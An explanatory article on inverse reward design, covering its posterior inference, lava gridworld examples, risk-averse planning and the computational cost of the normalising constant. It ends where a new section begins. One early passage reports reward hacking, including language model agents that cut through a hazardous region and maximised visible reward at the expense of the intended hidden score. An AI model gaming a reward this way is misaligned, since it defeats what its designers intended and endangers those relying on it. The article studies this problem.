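# Inverse Reward Design: Computational Cost, Gridworld Experiments and the Limits of Human Reward Specification

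## What inverse reward design is, and the two limits claimed for it

Inverse reward design (IRD) is a method for inferring what a person wants an artificial agent to do from the reward function the person wrote for it. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and the agent looks for behaviour that collects a high total. Those numbers normally define the agent's goal, but an agent using IRD treats them only as evidence about the goal and computes a probability distribution over the reward functions the person could have meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the method in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for the common situation in which someone writes a reward function with certain surroundings in mind and the agent later ends up in different ones.

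The survey *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, December 2018) gave two limits on how far IRD could scale. Heavy computation had kept the method inside gridworlds, small simulated maps of square cells where an agent moves one cell at a time. In theory, the method was also limited by people's ability to write a meaningful reward function in the first place. Both claims depend on details of the inference.

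### Reward functions and how they go wrong

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r, and a horizon H, the number of steps before the task ends. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. A world model is an MDP without the reward function. Somebody has to supply that function, and the formalism includes no method for choosing it.

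Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with linear rewards. The designer, who writes the reward function, picks measurable features and gives each a weight, and these weights form the vector w. A trajectory ξ is one complete run through the environment. Its feature counts φ(ξ) are the totals of each feature, and its reward is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). If dirt cells carry a weight of −1 and grass cells −3, a path over six cells of dirt earns −6, and a path over one cell of dirt and three of grass earns −10.

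*Inverse Reward Design* uses the running example of a robot called Rob. Rob's engineer, Alice, wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those and bases the reward on its output. When Rob encounters lava, the perception system has no category for it and produces a meaningless classification. The reward for that patch of ground is then arbitrary, and Rob may drive straight into it. Rob's planner is still working correctly, because it maximises the reward Alice wrote, called the proxy reward, with weights w̃. The true reward, with weights w*, represents what she wanted and penalises lava.

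An omission like this leads to what the safety literature calls a negative side effect. Misspecified rewards also lead to reward hacking, where an agent scores well in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Common examples are a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust to collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes the race.

In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) expects misspecified objectives to do more harm as AI systems become more capable, because people will deploy capable systems where more is at stake and because such systems are better at exploiting the gap between the written goal and the intended one.

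The gap is easy to reproduce with current agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of a 2017 set of safety gridworlds, several of which have a visible reward and a separate hidden score for what the environment's designers intended. In one, a supervisor is sometimes absent, and all four models took the shorter path through a hazardous region whether the supervisor was there or not. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. The prompts did not mention the objective, so some of these failures could be confusion. To check this, Çağatan and Zhao told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in a boat-race environment. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, about half of the achievable maximum.

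Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also argue on theoretical grounds, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, that careful reward-writing will not be enough. They start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward over outcomes will bring about catastrophic ones, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about those preferences. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's capability. The agent in their model maximises the proxy reward itself, which an IRD agent does not do.

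### From the written reward back to the intended one

In 2010, Satinder Singh and colleagues described the problem of choosing a reward function in terms of a true reward, a world model, a set of proxy rewards that the designer could write, and a model of how the agent will behave under each proxy. The designer must pick a proxy under which the agent's behaviour scores well on the true reward. In IRD, the agent works backwards to infer the true reward from the chosen proxy, the other proxies the designer could have written, the behaviour model, and the world model that the designer had in mind, which is the training environment. The agent must then act in a new world model, the test environment.

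In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described the commercial version. A company that makes household robots builds a giant warehouse designed to represent the homes its product will enter. It hires roboticists, who adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in the warehouse. IRD is meant to give a principled account of what the robot should be unsure about once it leaves, using the fact that the roboticists wrote the reward for that warehouse. Hadfield-Menell also gave a reason not to discard the written reward. The field settled on reward functions as a way to communicate goals, presumably because they convey a lot of information.

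One assumption connects the proxy to the true reward. A designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. The assumption leaves open whether the weights are right, and whether the proxy works anywhere else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write it as

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the agent's average feature counts when it follows the proxy w̃ in the training environment. The agent is modelled as slightly noisy, taking a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)). The number β is the designer's accuracy. At β = 0 the designer picks proxies at random, and as β grows the designer becomes increasingly certain to pick the best one. The proxy's weights affect the right-hand side only through the behaviour they cause, so two proxies that make the agent do the same thing in training get the same probability,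 even if their weights differ.

The exponential form is a standard model of human choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that it covers many other kinds of feedback to a robot, including demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and switching the robot off. Each case needs a set of options that the person chose from and a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour. For a proxy reward, the options are all the reward functions the designer could have written, and the rule is to run the agent on each of them. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form as the model that assumes the least about a person beyond the fact that their choices fall, on average, within some fixed margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β. They also note that when nobody observes the set of options directly, the robot may guess it wrongly, which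 makes the inference less accurate.

Bayes' rule turns the model around. For a candidate true reward w with prior probability P(w), the posterior, meaning its probability once the agent has seen the proxy, is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃′) dw̃′

The normalising constant Z(w) is an integral, or a sum if the set is finite, over every proxy w̃′ that the designer could have written, where φ̃′ is the behaviour that each would have produced. Z(w) takes a lot of computation because the designer could have written an enormous number of proxies, and each needs its own planning run to compute the best or nearly best behaviour under that reward.

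The method resembles inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which an agent watches someone act and infers the reward behind the actions. In IRD, the agent observes a written reward function instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare the method to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually conclude that some are not, since a speaker who meant all would have said "all". IRD likewise considers the alternatives the designer passed over, which enter the calculation through Z(w).

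### A worked example with lava

Suppose Alice can measure three features of a path, the numbers of dirt, grass and lava cells it crosses. Her training environment has two paths to the target. One crosses six cells of dirt, with feature counts (6, 0, 0), and the other is a shortcut over one cell of dirt and three of grass, with counts (1, 3, 0). To keep Z(w) down to two terms, suppose she can write only two proxies, one favouring each path, and the robot always takes the path its proxy ranks higher. Alice writes the proxy that ranks the dirt path higher. Let β = 0.5, and suppose there are three candidates for the true reward, equally probable beforehand.

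| Candidate | Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Reward of dirt path | Reward of grass path | Likelihood of Alice's proxy | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1 | (−1, −3, 0) | −6 | −10 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| w2 | (−1, −3, −10) | −6 | −10 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| w3 | (−1, −0.5, 0) | −6 | −2.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

For w1 the likelihood is e^(−3) / (e^(−3) + e^(−5)), or about 0.88. For w3 it is e^(−3) / (e^(−3) + e^(−1.25)), or about 0.15. The numerators are identical because all three candidates assign −6 to the dirt path. The likelihood is lower for w3 only because its denominator, Z(w), is larger, which reflects that a designer who hardly minded grass would probably have written the other proxy. So an agent can't save computation by leaving out Z(w), because in this example that would give each candidate a posterior probability of one third.

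The tie between w1 and w2 is central to the method. They assign very different weights to lava, but neither training path crosses any, so the −10 is always multiplied by zero. Changing β doesn't break the tie. A very large β reduces w3's probability to almost zero and leaves w1 and w2 with a half each. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, a follow-up in which the agent asks the designer questions, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) list among their limitations that the agent cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. The prior over lava's weight therefore carries over unchanged to the posterior. A candidate that rewards lava, say (−1, −3, +10), would also get a likelihood of 0.88. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report from the conference where the Berkeley group presented IRD, describes the method this way, with lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent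 and lava-seeking rewards all equally likely.

Mindermann and colleagues illustrate the same problem with flight shopping. Alice wants a cheap flight but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first writes a reward that penalises only price, and her agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She then adds a penalty for stops. The agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she considers the job done. Overnight flights never caused a mistake in training, so she never thought to penalise them. IRD can infer from her final reward only that the $7 flight was the right one, and a human assistant with the same information couldn't work out her view of overnight flights either.

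### Acting on an uncertain reward

A posterior alone does not keep a robot out of the lava. For example, Rob might be in a test environment with two routes to the target, one over three cells of dirt and one of lava, (3, 0, 1), and a detour over eight cells of dirt, (8, 0, 0).

| Route | Reward under w1 | Under w2 | Under w3 | Expected reward | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across the lava | −3 | −13 | −3 | −7.6 | −13 |
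| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

If Rob maximises expected reward, he crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in their appendix that maximising expected reward over a posterior is the same as planning with the average weights, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. Here the average weight on lava is about −4.6, and the detour adds five cells of dirt at −1 each. Rob therefore acts as if he were certain that Alice mildly dislikes lava, although that preference matches none of the three candidates.

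They therefore use risk-averse planning. The agent draws a set of samples {wᵢ} from the posterior and chooses the trajectory whose reward is highest under the worst of them:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of ( min over wᵢ of wᵢ·φ(ξ) )

The worst case is −13 for the lava route and −8 for the detour, so Rob takes the detour. The agent can pick the worst sample once for the whole trajectory, as here, or separately at every step. Picking it at every step is more cautious and did better in the group's preliminary comparison. They guess that this is because a single sample then only has to capture the worst case for one type of terrain, rather than for every type at once.

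Unlike expected reward, worst-case reward can rank the routes differently depending on where one puts the zero point of the features. If we subtract the lava route's feature counts from both routes, crossing the lava becomes (0, 0, 0) and the detour becomes (5, 0, −1). The lava route now scores 0 under every candidate. The detour scores −5 under w1 and w3 and +5 under w2, so its worst case is −5. The risk-averse robot therefore drives into the lava, even though the world and the posterior haven't changed.

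Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this and tried three reference points: the robot's initial state, the feature counts from training, and a correction for the total reward available in the environment. The training counts worked best in their tests. In the example, those counts are (6, 0, 0), which gives the lava route a worst case of −7 and the detour −2, so Rob takes the detour again. They suspected that the right choice depends on the situation, and that theirs worked because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

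Caution can also reduce Rob's reward, even when the computation causes no problems. Suppose the strange red cells are really gold, and the true reward is (−1, −3, +10). As long as w2 is among the samples, Rob still takes the detour and collects −8 instead of +7.

### Where the two limits come from

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged most of this. Their discussion of limitations begins with the gold example, where risk-averse planning keeps a robot away from good surprises as well as bad ones. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the posterior well.

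On computation, *Inverse Reward Design* says that its approaches rely on explicitly solving a planning problem and that this "is a bottleneck during inference". To handle complex environments, it proposes agent models that plan approximately or use meta-learning, in which a system trained on many tasks learns new ones quickly.

"Inverse Reward Design" lists the restriction to linear rewards as another key limitation. IRD cannot do well unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or to something close to it. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, for instance, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent Alice's wishes, and the agent would spread its probability over wrong reward functions.

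The last limitation they give is that their simple exponential model of the designer treats errors as independent, while real designers may err systematically. The group planned richer error models and studies with human subjects. The 2017 experiments used no human designers, and the proxies were either random or fixed in advance by the experimenters.

NIPS (2017), the conference now called NeurIPS, published its three reviews of the paper. Reviewer 1 recommended acceptance and liked the formulation, but thought the experiments most needed improvement. They were "simple toy MDPs", correctly executed and suitable as illustrations, and the reviewer wanted to see "a real-world MDP, where reward is obtained from a human", as well as a discussion of the complexity of the approximations to Z(w). Reviewer 2 was confused by the normalising constant, having expected an integral over true rewards and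 found one over proxies, and revised the score after the authors clarified the section. The reviewer also asked what to do about the prior, which matters because it alone determines what the agent believes about lava. Reviewer 3 observed that the test problems were designed specifically to investigate IRD.

In a report that year, the Future of Life Institute similarly called the results encouraging but said it was unclear how well they would carry over to more complex settings. In the gridworld version of reward hacking, the agent protects itself by detecting that two sensors that agreed in training now disagree. Such disagreements might be much harder to detect in a complex environment.

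Carroll's survey, dated 11 December 2018, restates these worries as claims about scale. It compares seven approaches to getting AI systems to do what people want, looking at the kind of input each needs from people, what it assumes about them, what it produces, and how it scales. Carroll wrote that IRD is computationally limited because it "seems challenging, and as such is currently restricted to simple gridworlds", and that in theory it seems "only as scalable as the ability for humans to specify any meaningful reward function".

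The survey gives no argument for the computational claim beyond the word "challenging", but it does give one for the claim about people. IRD assumes that the designer is approximately rational at writing rewards for the training environment, which requires being able to write a workable reward for it. In a sufficiently complex environment, perhaps nobody can. Carroll's example is running an economy. Elsewhere, the survey says that people cannot demonstrate how to run an economy near-optimally but might still be able to say which of two possible courses for it they prefer. So the worry is about written rewards, and it need not extend to every way of telling a machine what one wants.

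The two claims would also fail for different reasons. The computational claim is qualified by "currently", and faster planning or a better approximation to Z(w) could make it out of date. Neither would affect the claim about people, because a designer whose rewards don't work even in the training environment gives the inference very little information. Carroll did say, however, that writing a near-optimal reward for an economy might be hard "without access to a simulator", which leaves open how well a designer could do with one.

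## Theory: why the inference needs so many planning runs

Nearly all of IRD's computation goes into one term of the posterior, the normalising constant Z(w). The numerator, exp(β w·φ̃), takes little computation. The agent runs its planner once on the reward Alice wrote and records the feature counts φ̃ of the resulting behaviour. It can then score any candidate weights w by taking their dot product with φ̃, so scoring a thousand candidates still takes only one planning run.

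Z(w) sums the same expression over every proxy Alice could have written, and the agent must plan with each one she didn't write to get its feature counts. Each candidate w has its own Z(w), because the sum measures how well the proxies would have done if w were the true reward.

### Why ordinary sampling does not remove Z(w)

Statisticians usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to sample from a posterior whose normalizing constant they can't compute. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the sampler holds one candidate w at a time. It proposes another, w′, computes the ratio of the posterior probability of w′ to that of w, and moves to w′ with a probability that depends on this ratio. Over many steps, it visits candidates in proportion to their posterior probability. Any factor that all candidates share cancels in the ratio.

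Bayes' rule divides everything by the overall probability of seeing Alice's proxy, and that factor does cancel. Z(w) doesn't. If the sampler is as likely to propose w′ from w as the reverse, the ratio for the move is

[P(w′) exp(β w′·φ̃)] / [P(w) exp(β w·φ̃)] × Z(w) / Z(w′)

and the two constants at the end are different numbers. In the lava example, let the sampler sit at w1 and propose w3, the candidate that hardly minds grass. The priors are equal and both candidates give the dirt path −6, so the first factor is 1. Z(w1) is e^(−3) + e^(−5), about 0.057, and Z(w3) is e^(−3) + e^(−1.25), about 0.336. The sampler should therefore accept the move about one time in six. A sampler that ignored the constants would accept it every time.

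*MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2012; first released in 2006) introduced the term "doubly intractable" for this situation. An MCMC estimate is exact only after infinitely many steps, and here each step also requires an intractable computation. One of the paper's examples is the Ising model, a lattice of magnets that each point up or down, where the normalizing constant is a sum over every arrangement of the magnets. The sum has too many terms to compute, though each term is easy to calculate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also call IRD doubly intractable, but there each term requires solving a planning problem.

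### Counting planning runs

Suppose the agent scores P candidates and estimates Z(w) for each from N proxies drawn at random from those Alice could have written. If it plans afresh for each candidate, it needs P × N planning runs, or ten million for 10,000 candidates and 1,000 proxies.

Most of these runs repeat earlier ones. Planning with proxy i produces feature counts φᵢ that depend on that proxy and the training environment. The agent uses the candidate w only afterwards, to compute w·φᵢ. It can therefore plan once per proxy, store the N sets of feature counts, and reuse them for every candidate. The total falls to N runs, plus the single run for Alice's own proxy that every method needs. Mindermann and colleagues store sample trajectories this way, and their agent finishes all its planning before it queries the designer.

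Storing the counts loses no accuracy, but the weights must still be multiplied by the feature counts P × N times. If the rewards have 50 weights, that is about half a billion elementary operations for the figures above, which an ordinary computer finishes quickly. The arithmetic becomes a burden only for very large sets. Mindermann and colleagues normally used a million candidates, but cut them to 10,000 for the one comparison in which every candidate also served as a possible proxy. With a million of each, that comparison would have required a trillion of these multiplications.

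The stored counts also apply only to one training environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and multiplies the resulting likelihoods. Each environment then has its own normalising constant, so five environments with 1,000 sampled proxies each would need 5,000 planning runs.

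### What a random sample of proxies can miss

The N-run method loses accuracy through sampling. Z(w) is meant to penalise candidates under which Alice could easily have done better with another proxy. If the sample contains none of those better proxies, the penalty disappears.

In the lava example, if the sample is a single proxy that leads to the dirt path, every candidate gets the same estimate, e^(−3), and the posterior goes back to one third each, as if the agent had left Z(w) out. The risk of missing an important proxy shrinks slowly as the sample grows. If one proxy in a thousand produces the behaviour that a candidate rewards highly, a random sample of 1,000 proxies misses it 37% of the time.

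Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add the candidate itself to the sample. The agent plans with w as though Alice had written it, gets feature counts φ_w, and uses

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

This is their Sample-Z method, which takes N + P runs because each candidate now needs its own. In the miniature example, planning with w3 produces the grass path, so the estimate for w3 now includes the missing e^(−1.25). With a sample of one proxy plus the candidate, the posterior becomes 0.44, 0.44 and 0.13, fairly close to the exact values of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08.

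The equation in *Inverse Reward Design* differs slightly in its first term, which is w·φ_w, with no exponential and no β. This is almost certainly a misprint. For w1 the term would be −6, and with the example's two proxies as the sample the remaining terms sum to only 0.057, so the normalising constant and the probability would both be negative. The paper also proves that adding a constant to every trajectory's feature counts leaves the exact posterior unchanged, and the printed version breaks this property. When every term is an exponential, the shift multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount. Ratner and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2017 paper, put an exponential on every term of their own estimate, which is a plain average over sampled proxies without the candidate's own term.

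Adding the candidate has its own drawback, because its behaviour then counts as much as one random draw, even if only one proxy in a million would have produced it. When β is large, this term can dominate the sum, making the estimate of Z(w) too high. The agent then gives the candidate too little probability.

### Replacing proxies with trajectories

The group's other approximation, MaxEnt-Z, sums over trajectories in the training environment and leaves the alternative proxies out altogether:

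Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ )^β

This is the constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a demonstrator picks trajectories by the same exponential rule that IRD uses for the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret the result as learning from imagined demonstrations. The agent works out how it would behave under Alice's proxy, pretends that Alice gave β demonstrations with those feature counts, and infers the reward from them. A higher β means that the agent thinks Alice is better at writing rewards, so it imagines more demonstrations.

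Summing over trajectories sounds worse than summing over proxies. With four moves and 20 steps there are 4²⁰ action sequences, or about a trillion, from a single starting cell. But trajectories share their steps, so a program can work backwards from the end. If moves have certain outcomes, the sum over everything that can happen from state s at step t is

z_t(s) = Σ over actions a of exp(w·φ(s, a)) · z_{t+1}(s′)

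where s′ is the state that action a leads to. One backward sweep through the states replaces the trillion terms. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) puts the cost of computing this constant in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions times the horizon, which is also roughly what a basic planner needs. Proxies have no such shared structure, because each one affects the sum only through the behaviour that a planner finds for it. The agent therefore needs one sweep per candidate and one run for Alice's proxy, about P + 1 in all.

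With only two paths in the training environment, MaxEnt-Z gives 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08, the same as the exact answer to two decimals. The two methods give different answers when the environment contains many trajectories that no proxy would produce. If the example also had 1,000 wandering routes, each over ten cells of dirt, the exact posterior would stay the same, because neither of Alice's two proxies would send the robot along any of them. MaxEnt-Z would count all 1,000, because it compares the robot's behaviour with every physically possible trajectory instead of comparing Alice's proxy with the other one she could have written. The extra routes would add the same amount to the sum for every candidate, which would reduce the differences between candidates and raise w3's probability from 0.08 to 0.23.

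*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this constant as the main computational challenge in maximum-entropy methods, because it is hard to compute when the state space is large or continuous. Its method estimates the constant from sampled trajectories, which reintroduces sampling error.

### Would the exchange algorithm help?

Murray and colleagues also proposed a way to make the troublesome constants cancel, which they call the exchange algorithm. Applied to IRD, it would work as follows. The sampler holds w and proposes w′. It then invents a proxy v by simulating a designer whose true reward is w′, and accepts the move according to

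[P(w′) exp(β w′·φ̃)] / [P(w) exp(β w·φ̃)] × exp(β w·φ_v) / exp(β w′·φ_v)

No Z appears, and the last fraction acts as a one-sample estimate of Z(w)/Z(w′). Each estimate is noisy, but the sampler still converges to the correct posterior.

Drawing v is the difficult step. *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) describes the exchange algorithm as suited to models whose likelihood cannot be evaluated but which readily generate synthetic data. Generating data is harder in IRD, because the simulated designer picks a proxy v with probability proportional to exp(β w′·φ_v), and finding φ_v takes a planning run. If the set of proxies is small enough to plan for all of them, drawing v is easy, but then so is computing Z(w) directly, and the exchange algorithm saves nothing.

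For a large set of proxies, the agent could use rejection sampling. It plans once with w′ to find m, the highest reward achievable in the training environment if w′ were true. Then it draws proxies at random, plans with each, and accepts each with probability exp(β(w′·φ_v − m)), stopping at the first it accepts. That proxy is an exact draw. In the lava example this takes fewer than two tries on average. But if one proxy in a hundred leads to near-best behaviour and the rest do very badly, it takes about a hundred tries, and the sampler has to repeat the process for every proposal.

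Murray and colleagues could use algorithms that draw exactly from an Ising model, and they tested the method on a lattice of 10 by 30 magnets. No similar algorithm exists for an arbitrary planner. *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) reviews a common workaround, which runs a second Markov chain inside every step to get an approximate draw. In IRD, every step of that inner chain would need a planning run, so the workaround would only shift the planning runs from estimating Z(w) to simulating the designer.

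### What grows as the task gets harder

So far a planning run has counted as one unit. On a 10-by-10 grid with four actions and 20 steps, a basic planner updates a value for every combination of state, action and step, or 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 updates. A laptop does that in around a millisecond.

Each thing that can change multiplies the number of states. If the robot can push one box around the grid, a state has to record the positions of both the robot and the box, so there are 10,000 states and 800,000 updates. Two boxes take 80 million updates and three take 8 billion. Objects that stay put add no states, so Mindermann and colleagues could place 20 of them on a grid and still have only 100 states. A robot arm with seven joints and ten recorded positions per joint has ten million states, not counting any objects on the table. Ratner and colleagues used such an arm and avoided listing the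 states by using a motion planner, which searches for one good trajectory. In tasks where the agent has to learn its behaviour with a deep neural network, a single run can take hours.

The number of possible proxies grows with the number of weights. If each weight can take three values, four weights give 81 proxies and 20 weights give about 3.5 billion. The hardest of the 2017 experiments had 50 weights, which would give about 7 × 10²³ proxies. At one millisecond per proxy, planning for all of them would take about 23 trillion years.

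This count makes the problem look worse than it is, because Z(w) depends on behaviour, and many proxies lead to the same behaviour. Grouping them gives

Z(w) = Σ over behaviours b of m_b · exp(β w·φ_b)

where m_b is the number of proxies that produce b. Giving Alice a lava weight triples the number of proxies on a three-value grid, but her training environment has no lava, so the weight produces no new behaviour. Every m_b triples, and the factor cancels from the posterior. A shopping agent choosing one of 100 flights has at most 100 best choices, however many features each flight has. Mindermann and colleagues relied on this when they kept only a random pool of proxies, reasoning that most possible behaviours would survive even if most reward functions didn't.

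The number of planning runs needed therefore depends on how many features the training environment forces the designer to trade off and how rare good behaviour is among the proxies. A random sample of proxies estimates Z(w) well when many proxies lead to decent behaviour and badly when very few do. A high β makes the estimate worse in the second case, because almost all of Z(w) then comes from the few best proxies.

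### A cost comparison

The table uses N = 1,000 sampled proxies. The other figures are round-number assumptions: P = 10,000 candidates, 100 tries for each simulated designer in the exchange algorithm, and one machine doing one run at a time. The last two columns assume a millisecond per run, as on a small grid, and an hour, as for an agent that trains a neural network. They leave out the run for Alice's own proxy where it makes no visible difference.

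| Method | Planning runs | At 1 millisecond each | At 1 hour each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan afresh for every candidate | P × N = 10,000,000 | 2.8 hours | 1,140 years |
| Store the proxies' feature counts | N = 1,000 | 1 second | 42 days |
| Sample-Z, with stored counts | N + P = 11,000 | 11 seconds | 1.3 years |
| MaxEnt-Z | P + 1 = 10,001 | 10 seconds | 1.1 years |
| Exchange algorithm | 100 × P = 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 114 years |

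On the small grid, every method is feasible, even the naive one. If each planning run takes an hour, only the stored-counts method finishes within a few months. MaxEnt-Z needs less computation than stored counts only when there are fewer candidates than sampled proxies, despite its reputation for needing little. Its estimated time with hour-long runs is also optimistic, because an environment that needs a neural network usually has too many states for an exact sweep.

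The methods also differ in how well they use extra machines. The N proxies can be processed separately, so 1,000 machines could finish the 42 days of work in about an hour. An MCMC sampler's next candidate depends on whether it accepted or rejected the current one, so if each candidate needs its own planning run, a single chain has to do those runs one after another.

Once the agent has the posterior, it still needs at least one more planning run in the test environment to decide how to act. This planning does not depend on Z(w), but it becomes a harder kind of problem when the worst reward is chosen for a whole trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest linear programming for that case.

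### Which costs belong to the problem

Research since 2017 has produced alternatives to planning from scratch for every proxy. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first trains on experience that contains no rewards. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the agent must then return a policy for any reward function it is given "without any further planning or learning". One approach learns successor features, which are the discounted feature totals an agent can expect to collect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy. These are nearly the same as the φᵢ that Z(w) requires.

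Another approach learns a forward and a backward representation of the environment. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the agent averages the backward representation over states, weighted by reward, to get a short vector, then multiplies that vector by the forward representation to get the value of each action. In theory this handles any bounded reward, whereas successor features handle only rewards built from a preset list of features. IRD with linear rewards already has such a list, so either approach could replace N planning runs with one long training run and N quick evaluations.

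The theorem behind the second approach, restated in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026), guarantees an optimal policy for any bounded reward if the representations satisfy their defining equations exactly. A trained network satisfies them only approximately. In IRD, the resulting errors would end up in Z(w), and they could be largest for proxies unlike anything the network handled well in training.

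*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports timings for a related shortcut that replaces one planning step per task with one per basis function, a building block shared by all the tasks. With eight tasks and four basis functions, the exact method took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as the shortcut in two environments, close to the factor of two expected from the number of planning steps. The shortcut lost little accuracy. It did better than the exact method in five of 12 comparisons and worse in five, with no clear difference in the other two.

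Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, has a similar nested structure. Its original algorithm, PolicyWalk, proposes a reward and then plans with it to find the Q-values, the long-run value of each action in each state. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) reverse this order with ValueWalk, which proposes the Q-values and then computes the reward from them with one subtraction per state and action and no planning. They compared the two methods on three gridworlds, measuring the seconds needed per effective sample, meaning a posterior sample after adjusting for similarity between successive samples.

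| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with a better sampler | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 16 times as many states, PolicyWalk took almost 290 times as long and ValueWalk about four times as long. The middle row shows that much of PolicyWalk's slowness came from its sampler, which took small random steps.

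ValueWalk can't compute IRD's Z(w) as it stands, because the rewards it infers have a separate number for every state and action and rarely equal a weighted sum of a few features that a designer could have written. But MaxEnt-Z already treats a proxy as a set of demonstrations. An agent that accepts that approximation can run Alice's proxy, record what it does, and give the recording to any fast method for learning from demonstrations. It must keep the number of recordings in line with β, because unlimited copies of the same behaviour would make it far too confident in her.

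Those methods now work beyond gridworlds. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to fit an adjustable distribution over Q-values, which avoids both repeated planning and MCMC. They infer rewards in a lunar-landing task, a highway simulator and two Atari games, the Atari games from raw pixels. On 100 random gridworlds small enough to check, their 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method.

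Their results were weaker on bad cases, which matter most to a risk-averse IRD agent, such as one avoiding lava. They scored policies on the worst 10% of rewards in a reference posterior, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal behaviour under the true reward. Policies planned cautiously from the new method's posterior scored 49.7, compared with 62.1 for those planned from ValueWalk's. They take this as a sign that the method captures the extremes of the posterior less well than its centre.

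Some of the difficulty is provably inherent in inferring rewards, though less of it applies to IRD than to learning from demonstrations. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that recovering the complete set of rewards consistent with an expert can take at least as many observations as there are states, even in environments with a simple linear structure. Their proof uses experts who all act alike except in one state, so a learner that hasn't observed that state can't tell them apart. Checking one reward at a time avoids the problem in linear environments. The learner estimates how far the expert falls short of the best achievable result under that reward, and the number of observations it needs depends on the number of features and the horizon, not the number of states.

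An IRD agent doesn't need to watch an expert in every state, because it has the proxy and can run it anywhere in the training environment. It can also apply the same check. If Alice never made mistakes, the agent could rule out every candidate under which her proxy produces less than the best available behaviour. This would take one planning run per candidate. To weigh the remaining candidates against each other, the agent would still need to know what share of the possible proxies does equally well under each one.

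Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the number of demonstrations a learner needs for a reliable policy when it chooses which ones to request from an imperfect expert. The bound grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. For a 10 by 10 grid with five actions it is above a billion, though they don't claim it is tight. In their experiments, sampling the posterior took almost all the computing time. With 100 unknown rewards on a grid of that size, it took about five minutes per request on one processor thread.

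The P × N scaling came from organising the calculation wastefully, and the rapid growth with the number of states comes from planners that list every state. IRD requires neither, but the agent does have to know how the designer's alternatives would have performed. When good proxies are rare, a faster planner only lets it search through more bad ones. Mindermann and colleagues reduce this work by asking the designer to choose from a small menu of reward functions. If Alice chooses from five, Z(w) has exactly five terms, and five planning runs are enough for any number of candidates.

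## Theory: what the method requires of the person who writes the reward

Carroll's second claim is that IRD scales only as far as people's ability to write a meaningful reward, because IRD assumes that they write rewards approximately rationally for the training environment, and they may be unable to do that for an economy without a simulator.

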